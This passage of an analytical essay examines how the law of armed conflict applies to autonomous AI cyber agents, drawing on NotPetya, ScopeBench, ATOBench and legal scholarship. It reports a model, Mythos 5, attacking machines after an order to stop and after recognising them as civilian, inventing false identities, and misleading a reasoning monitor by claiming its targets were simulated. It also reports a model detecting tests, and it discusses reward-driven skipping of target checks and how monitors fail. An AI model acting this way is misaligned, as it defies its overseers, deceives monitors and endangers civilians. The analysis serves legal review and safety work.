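Suppose that the agent encounters 1,000 civilian machines and recognises 99% of them as civilian. It attacks the 10 it fails to recognise and 12% of those it recognises, the rate at which Mythos 5 continued after the explicit order to stop. It therefore attacks about 129 machines, including about 119 that it recognised as civilian. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% lowers the total only to about 121. Keeping the accuracy at 99% but cutting the rate of attacks on recognised machines from 12% to 1% lowers the total to about 20.

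| Recognised as civilian (p) | Attacked anyway (q) | Civilian machines attacked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12% | 129 |
| 99.9% | 12% | 121 |
| 99% | 1% | 20 |

The 12% comes from three of 25 replays with a single model, so it is only a rough guide to how other systems would behave. But the two kinds of error differ legally whatever the figure. The agent's attacks on the ten machines it fails to recognise may be reasonable mistakes, whereas its attacks on the other 119 deliberately target civilian objects.

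A written test on the law of armed conflict would measure only p. A language model could classify every machine in the test correctly and still attack some of them during a long mission, as the replays show. Testers need to watch what an agent does when a civilian object stands between it and its goal. They also need to read the full record, because most violations in ScopeBench were not visible in the outcome.

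A hard limit outside the model can also protect a civilian machine, even if the agent fails to recognise it as civilian or to hold back. UK AISI drew much the same lesson from its incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring each test as it runs and tighter controls on internet access.

However, a monitor that checks an agent's targets should rely on evidence about each machine and give little weight to the agent's own account of why an attack is allowed. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews an agent's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such conduct.

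## How can a system keep every encoded limit and still break the law?

No model in ScopeBench always kept to its limits, but an agent that did could still break the law of armed conflict, because the limits contain only what its designers thought to include. The designers may have missed a rule or worked from a wrong map of the network. An enemy may work out the limits and exploit them. Some of the law also requires an attacker to take certain actions, and a list of forbidden actions cannot make an agent take them.

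### Posing as the Red Cross

Even software that only defends its own side's network could break these rules, though it seems the least likely to do so. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, gave an example in a December 2025 piece for the Lieber Institute. An army rewards a defensive agent for minimising successful attacks, and the agent can create decoys, which are fake systems that mislead intruders. The agent learns from past data that intruders seldom attack systems linked to the ICRC, or reads online that the organisation has legal protection, so it disguises the army's systems as the ICRC's.

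The steps in this scenario are plausible, although Kwik and Wiese report no case in which it happened. They point out that agents can use decoys in ways their designers never programmed. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 invented false identities although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each successful intrusion, and that intruders succeed ten times a month against ordinary decoys but only four times against decoys disguised as Red Cross systems. The disguise saves 12 points a month, so training will favour it. Reach limits do not prevent this, because the agent never leaves its own network. A side-effect penalty stays at zero, because every hospital's computers keep working. The harm comes later, when attackers who have been fooled stop trusting the Red Cross sign and start attacking real medical systems that carry it.

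Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids improper use of the red cross and similar emblems. Kwik and Wiese argue that such misuse is a breach whether or not the operators intended or foresaw it. They cite a commentary on the Protocol which holds that any improper use is a breach, even if it deceives nobody. It would still be a breach if the intruder were another AI agent. Perfidy, which Article 37 forbids, does require an intent to deceive. It means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying their trust in legal protection.

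The treaty's wording supports them on the red cross but less on some other signs. Article 38 forbids states to "misuse deliberately" the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property. If a defensive agent copied a museum's protective emblem unprompted, its operators could argue that nobody had misused it deliberately.

Kwik and Wiese think that a purely defensive system may lawfully pose as an ordinary civilian network, which they compare to camouflage. Lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy. Some think the law forbids this only in support of an attack, while others think the ban also covers doing it to protect military operations. The law is also unsettled on whether a domain name or an internet address counts as a protected sign.

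To prevent such misuse, Kwik and Wiese suggest training the agent further on which domains, signs and addresses it must not imitate. They concede that this is technically difficult because the agent has so many possible actions and observations. A list of forbidden disguises has the same gap as a list of forbidden targets, because it might name the ICRC but leave out a small medical charity. Training also makes a forbidden disguise less likely but doesn't rule it out.

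A stricter remedy would be to have separate software limit the agent to a list of decoys that lawyers had approved, such as copies of the army's own retired servers. This would remove some of the inventiveness that Kwik and Wiese want to preserve, but an army has little need for decoys that resemble anyone else's systems. The digital emblem would help too, because its certificates are hard to forge, although an agent could still copy a hospital's name and web pages.

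Either remedy closes only this gap. Kwik and Wiese say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously objected to AI in purely defensive cybersecurity. Designers may have left other rules off their lists because nobody has raised those either.

### NotPetya

Stuxnet spread widely but did little harm outside its target, because a narrow trigger controlled its effects. The NotPetya malware destroyed data across the world in June 2017. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023), in *MACI NotPetya*, trace it to compromised updates of M.E.Doc, one of only two approved tax programs for companies that worked with the Ukrainian government. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but as far as anyone knows, no key to recover the data ever existed.

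NotPetya disrupted banks, power companies, airports and the metro in Ukraine. It also reached firms abroad, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. It spread only within local networks, not over the open internet. Companies that had never used M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, caught it through private connections to networks that had.

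The malware infected 10,000 machines at Merck within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2023). For about a week, the two hospitals of Pennsylvania's Heritage Valley health system were without the computer systems they used for surgery, cardiology and radiology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* calls this a threat to public health and safety. The October 2020 charges against the officers, who belong to Russian military intelligence, remain accusations. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too, Fortune (2018) reported.

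Estimates of the damage vary with which losses are included. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp cite a White House figure of more than $10 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice put the combined losses of a FedEx subsidiary, a large American drug maker and Heritage Valley at nearly $1 billion. Merck, presumably that drug maker, claimed more than $1.4 billion on its own, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

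The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If the total was $10 billion, $2 billion of it was elsewhere. Merck's claim and Maersk's $300 million loss would account for $1.7 billion of that, so ESET may have been counting infections rather than money.

Many of the losses fell on firms that the malware never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption spread to the affected companies' customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Lost profit alone would probably not count as damage under any of the legal positions described earlier, but the finding shows how much harm an estimate can miss if it covers only the infected machines.

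### Was NotPetya a war crime?

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, an American military lawyer, argued soon afterwards that NotPetya was a war crime if Russia was behind it and it counted as an attack. CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author* sets out their reasoning. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict, so the law of armed conflict applied. Banks, media organisations and civilian health networks are rarely military objectives. Power companies and airports might be dual-use objects, but nothing suggested that disabling them offered a military advantage. The malware was also indiscriminate, because whoever released it could not control where it went.

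It was harder to say whether NotPetya was an attack, since nobody was known to have died and it was still unclear whether the damage was permanent. Later evidence strengthens the case that it was. The malware wiped data irreversibly, and Fortune reported that Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers. That damage meets France's test and probably the standard agreed in Tallinn Manual 2.0. Under Israel and Denmark's view, NotPetya was an attack only if its makers could have expected it to cause physical harm, for example to hospital patients.

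Biller first asks whether the attacking state is in an armed conflict with the affected state. Russia and the United States were not in one, so peacetime law may govern the harm in Pennsylvania.

Governments did little to settle the matter. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate", which resembles the language of the law of armed conflict but doesn't cite it. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only Estonia and, later, the European Union directly mentioned international law when condemning NotPetya.

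A New Jersey appeals court considered whether the NotPetya cyberattack was warlike, but only to interpret insurance policies. Merck's insurers had refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile/warlike action". The court ruled against them in May 2023, reasoning that the exclusion would have to be stretched to cover a cyberattack on a noncombatant (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (Claims Journal, 2024) reports that the parties settled confidentially before the state's supreme court could rule. The ruling has no bearing on whether NotPetya was an attack under Article 49. Merck's status as a civilian company helped it against its insurers, and would also count against the attackers under the principle of distinction.

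### Which reach limit would have held?

NotPetya spread only through local networks and the private connections between them, yet it still reached hospitals in Pennsylvania. Nobody outside the operation knows whether its makers meant that restriction to protect anyone. But a more careful designer could easily choose the same limit, believing that a Ukrainian company's network ends in Ukraine.

| Reach limit | Victims abroad | Civilian firms in Ukraine | What the designers must know |
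|---|---|---|---|
| Local networks only | Exposed | Exposed | Every private link out of every network |
| Machines in Ukraine only | Spared, if locations are right | Exposed | Where each machine is, even inside a multinational's private network |
| Machines running M.E.Doc only | Mostly spared | Exposed | Who uses the program, including foreign firms' local offices |
| Approved organisations, with no onward spread | Spared | Spared, if every entry is a military objective | What each organisation does, and who depends on it |

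Only the last limit would have satisfied distinction, and the attackers had some of the information needed to apply it. WeLiveSecurity (2017), ESET's news site, explains that every organisation doing business in Ukraine has a unique identification number. Compromised versions of M.E.Doc let the attackers read this number and tell exactly whose network they were in. One of these versions dates from 15 May, six weeks before NotPetya struck.

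However, the number does not show what the organisation does or who relies on its computers. It also identifies only the organisation where the software enters. A machine at the far end of a private link may belong to someone else, so the limit must also forbid the software from spreading onward.

An attacker who relied on local networks being closed would need to be right about all of them, because software that spreads by itself can escape through a single open link. Suppose planners choose 200 networks, and each has a 99% chance of having no outside link. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are closed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A safer reach limit would therefore list the permitted machines and keep the software off all others.

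### An enemy who knows the limits

An enemy who learns of a hard limit can use it for protection. For example, if the software never acts on hospital computers, an enemy army can route its orders through a hospital. The army could discover the limit by watching which machines the software leaves alone, or by capturing a copy of the software.

The law restricts this kind of shielding. Article 51 forbids armies to use the presence of civilians to shield military objectives from attack, and Article 12 forbids the same use of medical units. Article 58 requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives and to take other precautions against the effects of attacks. Article 58 fits most networks better than Article 51, because a military program on a school's server may endanger the school's data without endangering people.

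An attacker still has duties towards civilians when the defender breaks the law. If an army uses a hospital's server, the server may become a military objective, but the attacker must still count harm to patients when judging proportionality. Under Article 13, a civilian hospital can lose its special protection only after it has ignored a warning. A program that removed a hospital from its list of forbidden targets as soon as it detected army traffic would break the law, even though its own rules permitted the attack.

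Margulies suggests that a state might breach Article 58 if it planted misleading data in its networks so that an enemy's software could not tell a government agency from a civilian body. Kwik and Wiese consider it lawful camouflage to pose as a civilian network. Both views can be right, because a disguise that is not perfidy may still endanger the civilians it copies.

An enemy can trick the attacking software by making civilian machines look military. The reverse trick, disguising military machines as civilian, is less dangerous because the software spares them and breaks no law. Suppose a trigger responds to a military program that runs on 20 military machines, and the enemy installs copies on 50 civilian ones. Of the 70 machines that now satisfy the trigger, 50 (about 71%) are civilian, and the software can attack all 70 within its limits. An attacker with no reason to suspect the trick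 may have made a reasonable mistake, but one who knows that the enemy plants such programs can hardly rely on them alone to identify military machines.

### What happens when the target supplies false evidence

In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how false evidence affects agents that carry out authorised penetration tests. Five language models looked for known weaknesses in a practice web shop. In half of the 450 runs, a program between the agent and the shop altered some of the shop's replies. The weaknesses remained, and the agent always had at least one way to discover the truth. A finding counted as verified only if the agent obtained real evidence of the weakness, reported it, and had a record that supported the report.

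| What the altered replies hid | When replies were altered | Verified with true replies | Verified with false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a shopping basket belonged to someone else | First two readings | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A piece of information in a login credential | First login only | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Direct proof that a test had worked | Every matching reply | 44.0% | 0% |

The basket test comes closest to distinction, because the agent has to establish whose property it is looking at. Verified findings fell only from 34 to 30 out of 75, which could be chance. But the false replies stopped after two readings, and an enemy would have no reason to stop sending them.

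In the test where the deception continued, no model verified anything. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, many of them repeats. In 19 runs they tried a different approach but never recovered the proof. Doubling the time in a smaller follow-up did not help either. The experiment varied the persistence of the false replies together with the kind of evidence they hid, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the drop in verification.

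The agents in this test mostly failed to confirm something true. *ATOBench* does not measure how often agents come to believe something false, which they would have to do to attack a civilian machine. The results do show that more activity does not indicate better verification. A rule requiring ten checks before an attack would achieve little if the enemy controlled the answers to all ten.

Margulies proposes that autonomous cyber systems combine several methods with different strengths, including one trained to detect tampering. But a second check adds little if it relies on the same planted evidence as the first. An agent inside an enemy's network should therefore have at least one check that uses evidence from outside that network, such as a report from a human source.

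### Duties that require action

Doing nothing incurs no side-effect penalty, but it does not satisfy Article 57's duties to verify targets, warn civilians and cancel unlawful attacks.

A reward can even discourage verification. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for the time it takes to check a target, and checking would catch every mistake. Without checks, 5% of its targets turn out to be civilian, and it loses 100 points for each civilian hit. The agent would lose 5 points on average by skipping a check, so it checks. If it then keeps learning from real operations, in which its operators discover only one civilian hit in ten, the average recorded penalty for skipping falls to 0.5 points. That is less than the penalty for checking, so the agent learns to skip.

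Designers can turn the duty to verify targets into a hard limit that blocks every attack unless the agent has recently completed a check. The limit guarantees that a check took place, but not that the attacker did everything feasible, which is what Article 57 requires. What is feasible depends on what other sources of information the army has, and the software may have no information about them.

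Warnings are harder to automate. A warning before a cyber operation may let the enemy disconnect the target, so commanders will often conclude that circumstances do not permit one. If designers make that exception the default, the program will never warn anyone. A better default would be to hold any operation likely to affect civilians until a person decides whether to warn them. The warning that Article 13 requires for hospitals has no exception for surprise, so the program should never waive it.

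The duty to cancel an attack has almost no practical effect when software spreads as fast as NotPetya. It infected about 111 machines per second in its first 90 seconds at Merck, so even a working recall order might have come too late. Stuxnet's makers had no way to recall it. One remedy is a permission that expires unless the operators renew it, so that the software stops if it loses contact. At NotPetya's speed, though, a one-minute permission would still cover about 6,700 machines. If the software could affect only one machine a minute, a person who took ten minutes to react could stop it after about ten machines. For some targets, commanders could rightly object that such a slow attack gives the enemy time to respond.

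Stopping also does not undo existing damage. If the software has encrypted data, someone can restore it later only if the software kept the key. When keeping the key and destroying it would give a similar military advantage, the duty to choose the least harmful means favours keeping it.

### Margulies's four precautions

Margulies groups the precautions for autonomous cyber systems under reconnaissance, coordination, repair and review. Part of each can be programmed, and the rest depends on the organisation that uses the system.

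| Precaution | What software can do | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Refuse to act on unmapped machines or on old maps | Gather the intelligence and decide what is feasible |
| Coordination | Require separate checks to agree | Choose checks that do not share the same weaknesses |
| Repair | Record every change and keep the means to reverse it | Get the repair to the civilians who need it |
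| Review | Keep a full record of observations and actions | Investigate, correct the system or withdraw it |

Margulies's strongest claim is that states must spy on an enemy's network in advance wherever this is feasible, because an autonomous system without a map of that network is "flying blind". He acknowledges that much of his proposal goes beyond existing law. In one of his examples, a state plants software in a rival's government networks during peacetime, ready to strike back if the rival attacks. The software would provide a better map, but it could also spread or misfire before any war began. Access to information also does not ensure restraint, since NotPetya's makers could identify the organisations they had entered and released it anyway.

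Coordination is the easiest to program. Margulies draws a comparison with the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed after software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor. He expects additional checks to cause little delay because machines can run them quickly. That is true of automated checks, but a report from a human source may take days.

Margulies considers repair the least practicable of the four and the furthest from existing law. An army may not want to send software repairs to an enemy, who may not want to install them. He suggests that an organisation similar to the ICRC could act as an intermediary. Offering a repair may also not be enough. A repair for the weakness that helped NotPetya spread had been available since March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it, and installing it afterwards would not have brought back their data.

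Review is mostly the organisation's responsibility. Margulies wants reviewers to be independent of the chain of command, to include civilian engineers who understand the system, and to consider whether the army should be using such software at all. They could change one input at a time and see how the output changes. If adding a single planted sign turned a decision to spare a school's server into a decision to attack it, they would have found a weakness to correct. They would also have to look for harm that the software never recorded. After NotPetya, for example, a review confined to the networks on the attackers' map would have missed the harm to hospitals in Pennsylvania.

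## Who must make the legal judgement, and how could the encoded limits be reviewed?

Article 57 assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only mean people. Lawyers now disagree about whether software may make part of the legal judgement after its operators have launched it. The answer matters because the software needs few legal rules if a person judges every target, but all of them if it judges targets itself.

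### Whether the law requires human judgement

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. Jensen, a law professor who used to advise American commanders in Iraq and the Balkans, sees no basis for adding a special condition to one kind of weapon, because the rules protect civilians in the same way whatever weapon an army uses.

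States have not agreed on such a condition either. Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over target selection. The United States sees human control as a useful means of following the law, but not as an end in itself. Britain adds that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

Jensen also points out that the person who releases a weapon often makes no legal judgement. In an example he takes from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, a pilot bombs a position in bad weather without seeing it. A targeting team that included a lawyer approved the position beforehand, and the pilot neither gathers intelligence nor analyses the law. The example shows that human judgement can come early and involve many people. But the team assessed that particular position, whereas nobody has assessed a server that an agent finds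 and selects by itself.

Jensen accepts that machines do not yet have human-like judgement, and that states may not use a system that cannot apply the precautions or call off an attack. But he wants lawyers to ask for the best possible application of the law, not the best that humans can manage, so he would prefer a machine if it spared more civilians than a careful officer would. It would be hard to show that a machine had achieved this, because experts disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive. Jensen also quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system could learn these rules, because it would need precise labels and the law's terms may be deliberately vague.

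ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the people who launch an attack must determine that it is lawful, because states and armed groups are abstract entities and only people can carry out their obligations. Machines may perform technical tasks, but whether an object is a military objective depends on context and values that no formula fully captures.

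The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the system. That person must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the system might make will be lawful. Nobody could be sure of that with an unrestricted system, so the ICRC asks for limits on the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. It also wants people to be able to supervise the system and switch it off, as far as feasible. It would ban systems whose effects their users cannot understand, predict and explain, and it considers systems that use machine learning likely examples.

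The 2025 paper concerns weapons that respond to physical sensors and does not discuss cyber weapons. But in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the ICRC applied the same principle to both kinds of weapon, saying that AI used in attacks must enable combatants to make the legal judgements themselves.

If states applied the ICRC's limits to networks, autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The computer that controls a radar might qualify, but a commercial server that an army rents would not, because only its use makes it a military objective.

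Some lawyers take an intermediate position and treat the precautions as a duty of care, which requires an attacker to make every feasible effort to prevent unlawful harm. On this view, built-in limits alone can be enough if a person has validated the target, technical data identify it easily, and it has no connection to civilian systems. The surroundings must also be predictable enough to rule out harm to civilians, and the software must abort when there is doubt. In all other cases, a person must be able to intervene during the operation, and an agent that adapts needs closer supervision than a fixed program.

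In practice, this position and the ICRC's would both largely confine unsupervised attacks to isolated military networks. Some lawyers think Stuxnet would have qualified for the narrow exception if its makers had used it in a war, but it spread so widely that they could hardly have ruled out every effect on civilians.

### Supervision at machine speed

Cyber operations are often too fast for a person to check each step. Suppose an agent proposes one action per second and a legal adviser needs two minutes to assess each. In an eight-hour shift, the adviser could assess 240 of the agent's 28,800 proposals. Approving the rest unread would not help. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, argue that pressing a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding why, is not human control in any substantive sense.

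The software could refer only doubtful cases to the adviser. If one proposal in 200 is doubtful, the adviser receives 144 cases, which take just under five hours to review. But the software would then determine which cases are doubtful, which is part of the legal judgement. If an agent misclassifies a clinic's server with high confidence, it will not refer the case to the adviser.

The ICRC does not accept speed as an excuse. If an attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed a person to intervene or civilians to be warned, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use it. This argument works well for a planned attack on a fixed target such as a power station, but it is weaker when a target is exposed for only a few seconds, because what is feasible depends partly on military considerations.

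Losing the ability to recall an agent matters much more than being unable to recall a missile. A commander might also reply that the alternative to the agent is a missile, which nobody can recall either. Jensen quotes two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that attackers have been unable to call back their projectiles since people first threw rocks at each other. But a missile usually lands soon after launch, at a place someone has chosen, while an agent may go on choosing targets for days.

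Speed is also a problem for Jensen's position, because if nobody can check in time, the software has to perform the whole analysis, including stopping when the facts change. Mythos 5 failed at something close to this when it kept attacking a target it had identified in its notes as a real outsider. Jensen's own condition would rule out leaving such an agent unsupervised.

### Automatic counter-attack

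Some defensive software could strike back at the source of an intrusion without waiting for a person. Nobody can approve its target in advance, because nobody knows who will attack or from where. Lawyers who hold the intermediate position want a person in control throughout any such operation.

Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, examines an imaginary program called Chaos that protects State A's networks. State B attacks, blocking the hostile traffic does not stop it, and Chaos disrupts computers in State B. If the two states are not already at war, a counter-attack serious enough to count as a use of force is unlawful unless it is self-defence. Chaos would have to establish four things:

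- State B is responsible for the operation, both in fact and in law.
- The operation is an "armed attack", a term from the law of self-defence that depends on how much death, injury and destruction it causes.
- Neither passive defences nor peaceful means such as negotiation would stop it.
- The response is proportionate to the attack, which is a different test from proportionality in the law of armed conflict.

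Haataja thinks that programmers could encode some of these judgements as technical thresholds, but that others involve political and strategic factors that are hard to encode. Deciding whether to act before an attack would be harder still. For example, State B might have planted software that could black out a city but not yet used it. If Chaos could delete that software, a counter-attack would hardly be necessary.

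During a war, State A no longer has to establish a right of self-defence before each operation, but the targeting rules apply. Intruders often work through other people's computers, so the computer an intrusion comes from may belong to a hospital that does not know about the intrusion and is still entitled to a warning.

Software that traces 95% of intrusions correctly and answers 200 a month would still strike the wrong party about ten times a month. Two such systems could also provoke each other. If each took one second to respond, they would exchange 600 strikes in ten minutes, probably before any minister had heard of the first.

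A state could automate the blocking and tracing of hostile traffic and leave any counter-attack to a person. Haataja finds that international law allows software to block such traffic within a state's own networks, and that few states would object if the software traced the source to gather intelligence. Waiting for a person to decide on a counter-attack delays the response when blocking fails, but the delay seems worth accepting when nobody has examined the target.

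### The steps of a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to the Protocol to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states, although the ICRC holds that every party to a conflict must make sure its weapons can be used lawfully.

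Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two Australian specialists in weapons reviews, set out a nine-step method for reviewing autonomous cyber systems in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Reviewers first examine how the code works, whether it can adapt, how much it does by itself, and how people can override it. They concentrate on "combat functionality", which covers everything that contributes to the use of violence, from searching for targets to causing damage. A classifier that selects machines for attack therefore needs review, even though it causes no damage itself.

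Reviewers then establish the system's normal or expected use and decide whether the system is a new weapon, means or method. If it is, they check that use against bans on particular weapons and against general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. If no existing rule covers it, they turn to the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". They also consider other international law, such as neutrality and human rights, and their own country's law. They finish with a conclusion and legal advice, which may attach conditions to approval.

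Tattersall and Copeland report that states interpret "in some or all circumstances" as covering a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. That use includes what the system is for, what kinds of target it attacks and how it reaches them. In a hypothetical case, the expected use might be to disable air-defence servers on one mapped military network, for up to 48 hours, without spreading beyond it. A review of that use would not cover releasing the same agent into a country's telephone network.

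States usually build a cyber weapon for one operation, which keeps the review narrow. But such a weapon seldom sends back enough information about its performance, so reviewers have to rely on data from testing and training.

It can also be hard to tell which part of the software does the harm. Stuxnet did its damage through a fairly innocuous command that changed the speed of certain machines. An agent that writes its own code may produce the same effect in a way no reviewer has seen. Tattersall and Copeland therefore want reviewers to focus on whether the effects are predictable. They give the example of software built to destroy files, as in the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Reviewers would need to know how it spreads, and whether the target's systems are distinctive enough to keep the damage away from connected civilian ones. If reviewers could not find out, they might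 recommend restricting its use.

Tattersall and Copeland also suggest that states treat their legal obligations as design criteria from the start. For a system with a side-effect penalty, reviewers should ask for the definition of harm, the weight of each kind of harm, and the value of λ. Otherwise they might approve a system that gives no weight to lost data or services.

### Updates and learning

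According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again after any change to its function or effects. This includes changes the software makes by learning, if they affect how it selects or attacks targets. Jensen likewise expects follow-up reviews of systems that learn on the battlefield. Tattersall and Copeland add that reusing a cyber weapon in a different operational context would probably require another review. The table applies these criteria to some likely changes.

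| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster storage of records | No | Targets and effects stay the same |
| Another approved target of the same kind | No, but commanders must judge that target | Article 57 applies to every attack |
| Same software in a different enemy network | Probably | The expected use has changed |
| New value of λ | Yes | The system will accept a different amount of harm |
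| New version of the underlying language model | Yes | The agent may behave differently under the same instructions |
| Learning during the operation | Yes, whenever it affects targets or effects | The system in use is no longer the one reviewed |

A review of one version of a model is poor evidence about the next, even if the developer presents the change as an improvement. In the simulated exercises described earlier, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in most runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in almost none. The rate rose with each new OpenAI model.

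The requirement in the last row nearly rules out learning during an operation, because no lawyer can review a system that changes every minute. Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the learned parameters before launch and submitting each new version for review. This only partly works for language-model agents, because their behaviour also depends on the notes they accumulate during a task. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that its victim was simulated, although nobody had retrained it. Reviewers therefore need to test the late stages of long missions as well as the first few steps.

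### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose reviewers run n independent trials and see no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on violation rate | Average violations in 10,000 missions at that rate |
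|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials cannot show that it is. No treaty gives an acceptable rate. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, so reviewers must choose the figure.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario, ten runs of each of 30 scenarios count as only 30 independent trials, not 300, and the bound is nearly 10%. Developers who repair a fault found in the trials need new trials before they can use the formula, because they have adjusted the system to fit the old ones.

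Missed violations weaken the result further. In ScopeBench, a check of outcomes alone would have caught only 41% of violations. If reviewers detect violations at that rate, 300 apparently clean trials give an upper bound of about 2.4% on the violation rate (1% divided by 0.41).

The hardest assumption to meet is that the trials resemble the real operation. An enemy's network is not drawn from the test set, and the enemy may alter it to mislead the software. If 90% of the situations in a war resemble the trials, 300 trials without a violation limit the violation rate to 1% in those situations, but set no limit for the other 10%. In the worst case, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. More trials of the same kind could not bring this worst-case rate below 10%. The agent may also detect that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra usually did.

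Engineers may be able to prove that a hard limit works if it is enforced outside the agent. For example, if separate software blocks every connection to an unlisted machine, they can inspect that software and try to prove that no output from the agent can bypass it. Such a proof would cover situations that no trial included, as long as the software runs as designed, but it would not show that every listed machine was a lawful target. Reviewers could reasonably demand proof for the hard limits, use trials for learned behaviour, and approve the system only for networks similar to those in the trials.

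### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Haataja notes that the 2012 version excluded cyber systems, and the January 2023 version kept that exclusion. American cyber agents therefore fall outside both requirements, but they remain subject to the law of armed conflict and to the Pentagon's general policy on legal review, which covers weapons that use cyber capabilities.

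The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

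Neither account mentions any agreement to include cyber systems. Liivoja and Väljataga observed in 2021 that the talks had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. The new text could cover such weapons if states chose a broad definition. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, a description that would fit an agent that finds and disables servers by itself. But the mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, and most cyber operations kill nobody. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous cyber systems, so the existing law of armed conflict has to govern them.

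### Who answers when a system errs

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for breaches. Using software does not remove that responsibility. But a reasonable mistake about a target is not a breach of distinction, so a state may owe no compensation for some of its system's errors.

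The rules on using force against other states and respecting their sovereignty are stricter. Haataja argues that a state can breach them through effects it never intended, including those of a programming error. The same would be true of a hypothetical version of Stuxnet that had learned its own way to reach its target. A state might be excused if its system mistakenly disabled a civilian server in the enemy's country, but if the system then spread to a neutral country and did serious damage there, the state could be in breach however careful it had been.

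Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Article 85 of the Protocol treats unlawful attacks on civilians as grave breaches only if they are wilful and cause death or serious injury, which excludes most harm to networks. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers attacks on civilian objects, but only if they are intentional. A commander who reasonably relied on a properly reviewed system would seldom meet either test, but a commander who knew that most of the machines the system flagged were civilian might do so.

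Jensen argues that there is no gap in responsibility for such errors, contrary to what critics of autonomous weapons fear, because Article 57 binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including senior commanders. He also holds those who develop, review and approve the weapon responsible. He cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative inquiries and sanctions, partly because these can work where prosecutors could not prove criminal intent.

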